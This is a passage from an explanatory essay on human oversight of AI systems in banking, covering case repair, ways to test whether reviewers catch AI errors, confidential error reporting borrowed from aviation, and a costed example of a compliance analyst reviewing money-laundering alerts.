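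Staff also need a way to reopen a case, which Lee and colleagues call "case repair". A branch manager could then record, for instance, that a bankruptcy followed a natural disaster. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) supports case repair with the broader argument that the person affected by a decision also needs room to understand and question it, though research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system.

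A reopened case can get lost in a queue. Kurz and colleagues propose rules for payments on hold, which would also suit refused loans. Each case has a responsible role and a deputy, a permitted next step, and deadlines for reviewing the case and updating the customer. If nobody acts in time, the case goes to someone more senior, but missing the deadline does not automatically approve the payment. The bank has to pay for the extra reviews, some of which will double the work on a case and still confirm the refusal.

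### Testing whether review works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a firm meets the EU AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a firm could pass while its overseers miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct wrong outputs. This tests oversight directly, but it takes expertise and money, and the result may not apply to another department or to the next version of the system.

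Nobody has defined "effective" oversight precisely, and neither method solves that problem. Langer and colleagues warn that without a standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm could justify its choice afterwards. Some errors are also hard to score. Two experts may agree that an analyst misread a payslip but disagree about whether a refusal was unfair, because fairness has several incompatible definitions. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Their paper is an argument about how to test oversight and reports no tests of its own.

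Planting errors is a cheaper way to test reviewers in their normal work. Airport security software does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. A bank could add files with known errors to an analyst's queue and remove them before they affected a customer. It would also have to include files in which the AI is right, because otherwise an analyst could get full marks by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test must count correct outputs that people leave alone as well as errors they catch.

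Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they don't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 files, the AI has got 40 of each analyst's files wrong, and each analyst overrides it 40 times. One corrects 30 errors and overturns 10 correct decisions, while the other corrects 2 errors and overturns 38 correct decisions. Both have an override rate of 4 per cent. A sudden fall in the rate is still worth investigating, since it could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading the files.

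Measuring performance with planted errors also takes time. If an analyst sees two a week and catches 10 of the first 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. That is too uncertain to decide a bonus, but a team of ten would produce a useful average in the same ten weeks. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, and staff who expect punishment for missing them may learn to recognise planted errors rather than real ones. It therefore makes sense to use the results first to change the screen or the workload.

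### Reporting mistakes without automatic punishment

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA removes their names before it shares what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

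Protecting people from punishment can greatly increase reporting. According to Sidney Dekker's book *Just Culture*, Danish air traffic controllers made about 15 reports a year before a 2001 law protected them from punishment, and more than 900 in the first year afterwards. Presumably the increase came from controllers reporting problems they would previously have kept quiet about, rather than from greater carelessness. The figures do not measure how many accidents the new reports prevented.

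How an organisation investigates errors also affects what employees tell it. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, argues that employees who know what investigators expect tend to give accounts that protect themselves. An analyst who fears a warning may say the file was unclear and omit that she stopped reading at page four. The bank might then rewrite its forms when it should have changed the workload.

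Not every mistake deserves protection from punishment. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without consulting readily available evidence against it from people who know of such evidence and follow the system anyway. According to the article, the first kind of mistake is plausibly negligent. But a letter on page nine of a file is less "readily available" to an analyst with forty files a day than to one with ten. A bank could promise not to punish a first honest mistake if the analyst reports it promptly. The promise would not cover concealment, dishonesty or repeated refusal to follow the procedure.

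Aviation's model of error reporting does not transfer easily to a bank. NASA, which receives the reports, is independent of the airlines, but a bank employee usually has to report a mistake to the employer that sets her bonus. Anonymity is difficult because the file records who signed it. The bank may also have to compensate the customer and tell its regulator, and its promise not to punish the employee does not bind a regulator or prosecutor. This matters most in anti-money-laundering work, where an analyst who realises that she closed a suspicious alert has to tell the nominated officer, which creates evidence of her mistake.

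### One analyst's alert queue

Suppose a compliance analyst at the invented bank reviews 48 money-laundering alerts in an eight-hour day, or one every ten minutes. An AI system rates each alert and summarises the reasons for suspicion. The table uses illustrative times to show how the measures might change her day.

| Measure | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how she decides | She writes down her own view before she sees the rating, and discusses two past alerts with her team leader | 2 minutes per alert and 12 minutes a day, plus the team leader's time |
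| One owner | The head of monitoring decides in writing which alerts the system may close | None of her time, but the owner must answer for those alerts |
| Time and power | She has no daily target, and overriding takes no more approvals than agreeing | The bank gives up a simple measure of productivity |
| Explanations and deadlines | Each payment on hold has a deadline and a deputy, and branch staff get wording they may lawfully use | 6 minutes a day |
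| Planted errors | One alert a day is a test | 12 minutes a day |
| Error reporting | She can report doubts about alerts she has closed | 6 minutes a day |

Each alert now takes 12 minutes, and the discussion, payments on hold and error reports take another 24 minutes a day. That leaves time for 38 alerts, one of which is a test, so she reviews 37 real alerts instead of 48. A team of ten that used to clear 480 alerts a day would need three more analysts to keep up.

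If the bank cannot afford them, it should start with the measures that take little of her time. Almost immediately, it can tell her about the system's known faults, remove the extra approval for overrides and name an owner with real powers. It could also ask her to write down her own view for only a random quarter of alerts, which would bring her up to about 42 real alerts a day. Letting the system close more alerts would save more time, but nobody would see its mistakes, so the owner should first have a sample of closed alerts checked.

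The changes could also affect which alerts she escalates. If the bank convinces her that wrongly closing an alert would be only 10 times worse for her than wrongly escalating one, instead of 50 times, she would escalate when the chance of a genuine case is at least about 9 per cent (1 in 11), rather than about 2 per cent. Fewer innocent customers would wait for their payments, but she would close a few more genuine cases.

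The bank's owner could not choose that trade-off freely and would have to defend it to the regulator. English courts treat suspicion as a possibility that is more than fanciful, so an alert can require a report even if the customer is probably innocent. The analyst has her own legal duty to report what she suspects, which the bank cannot remove even if it stops punishing her for honest mistakes.
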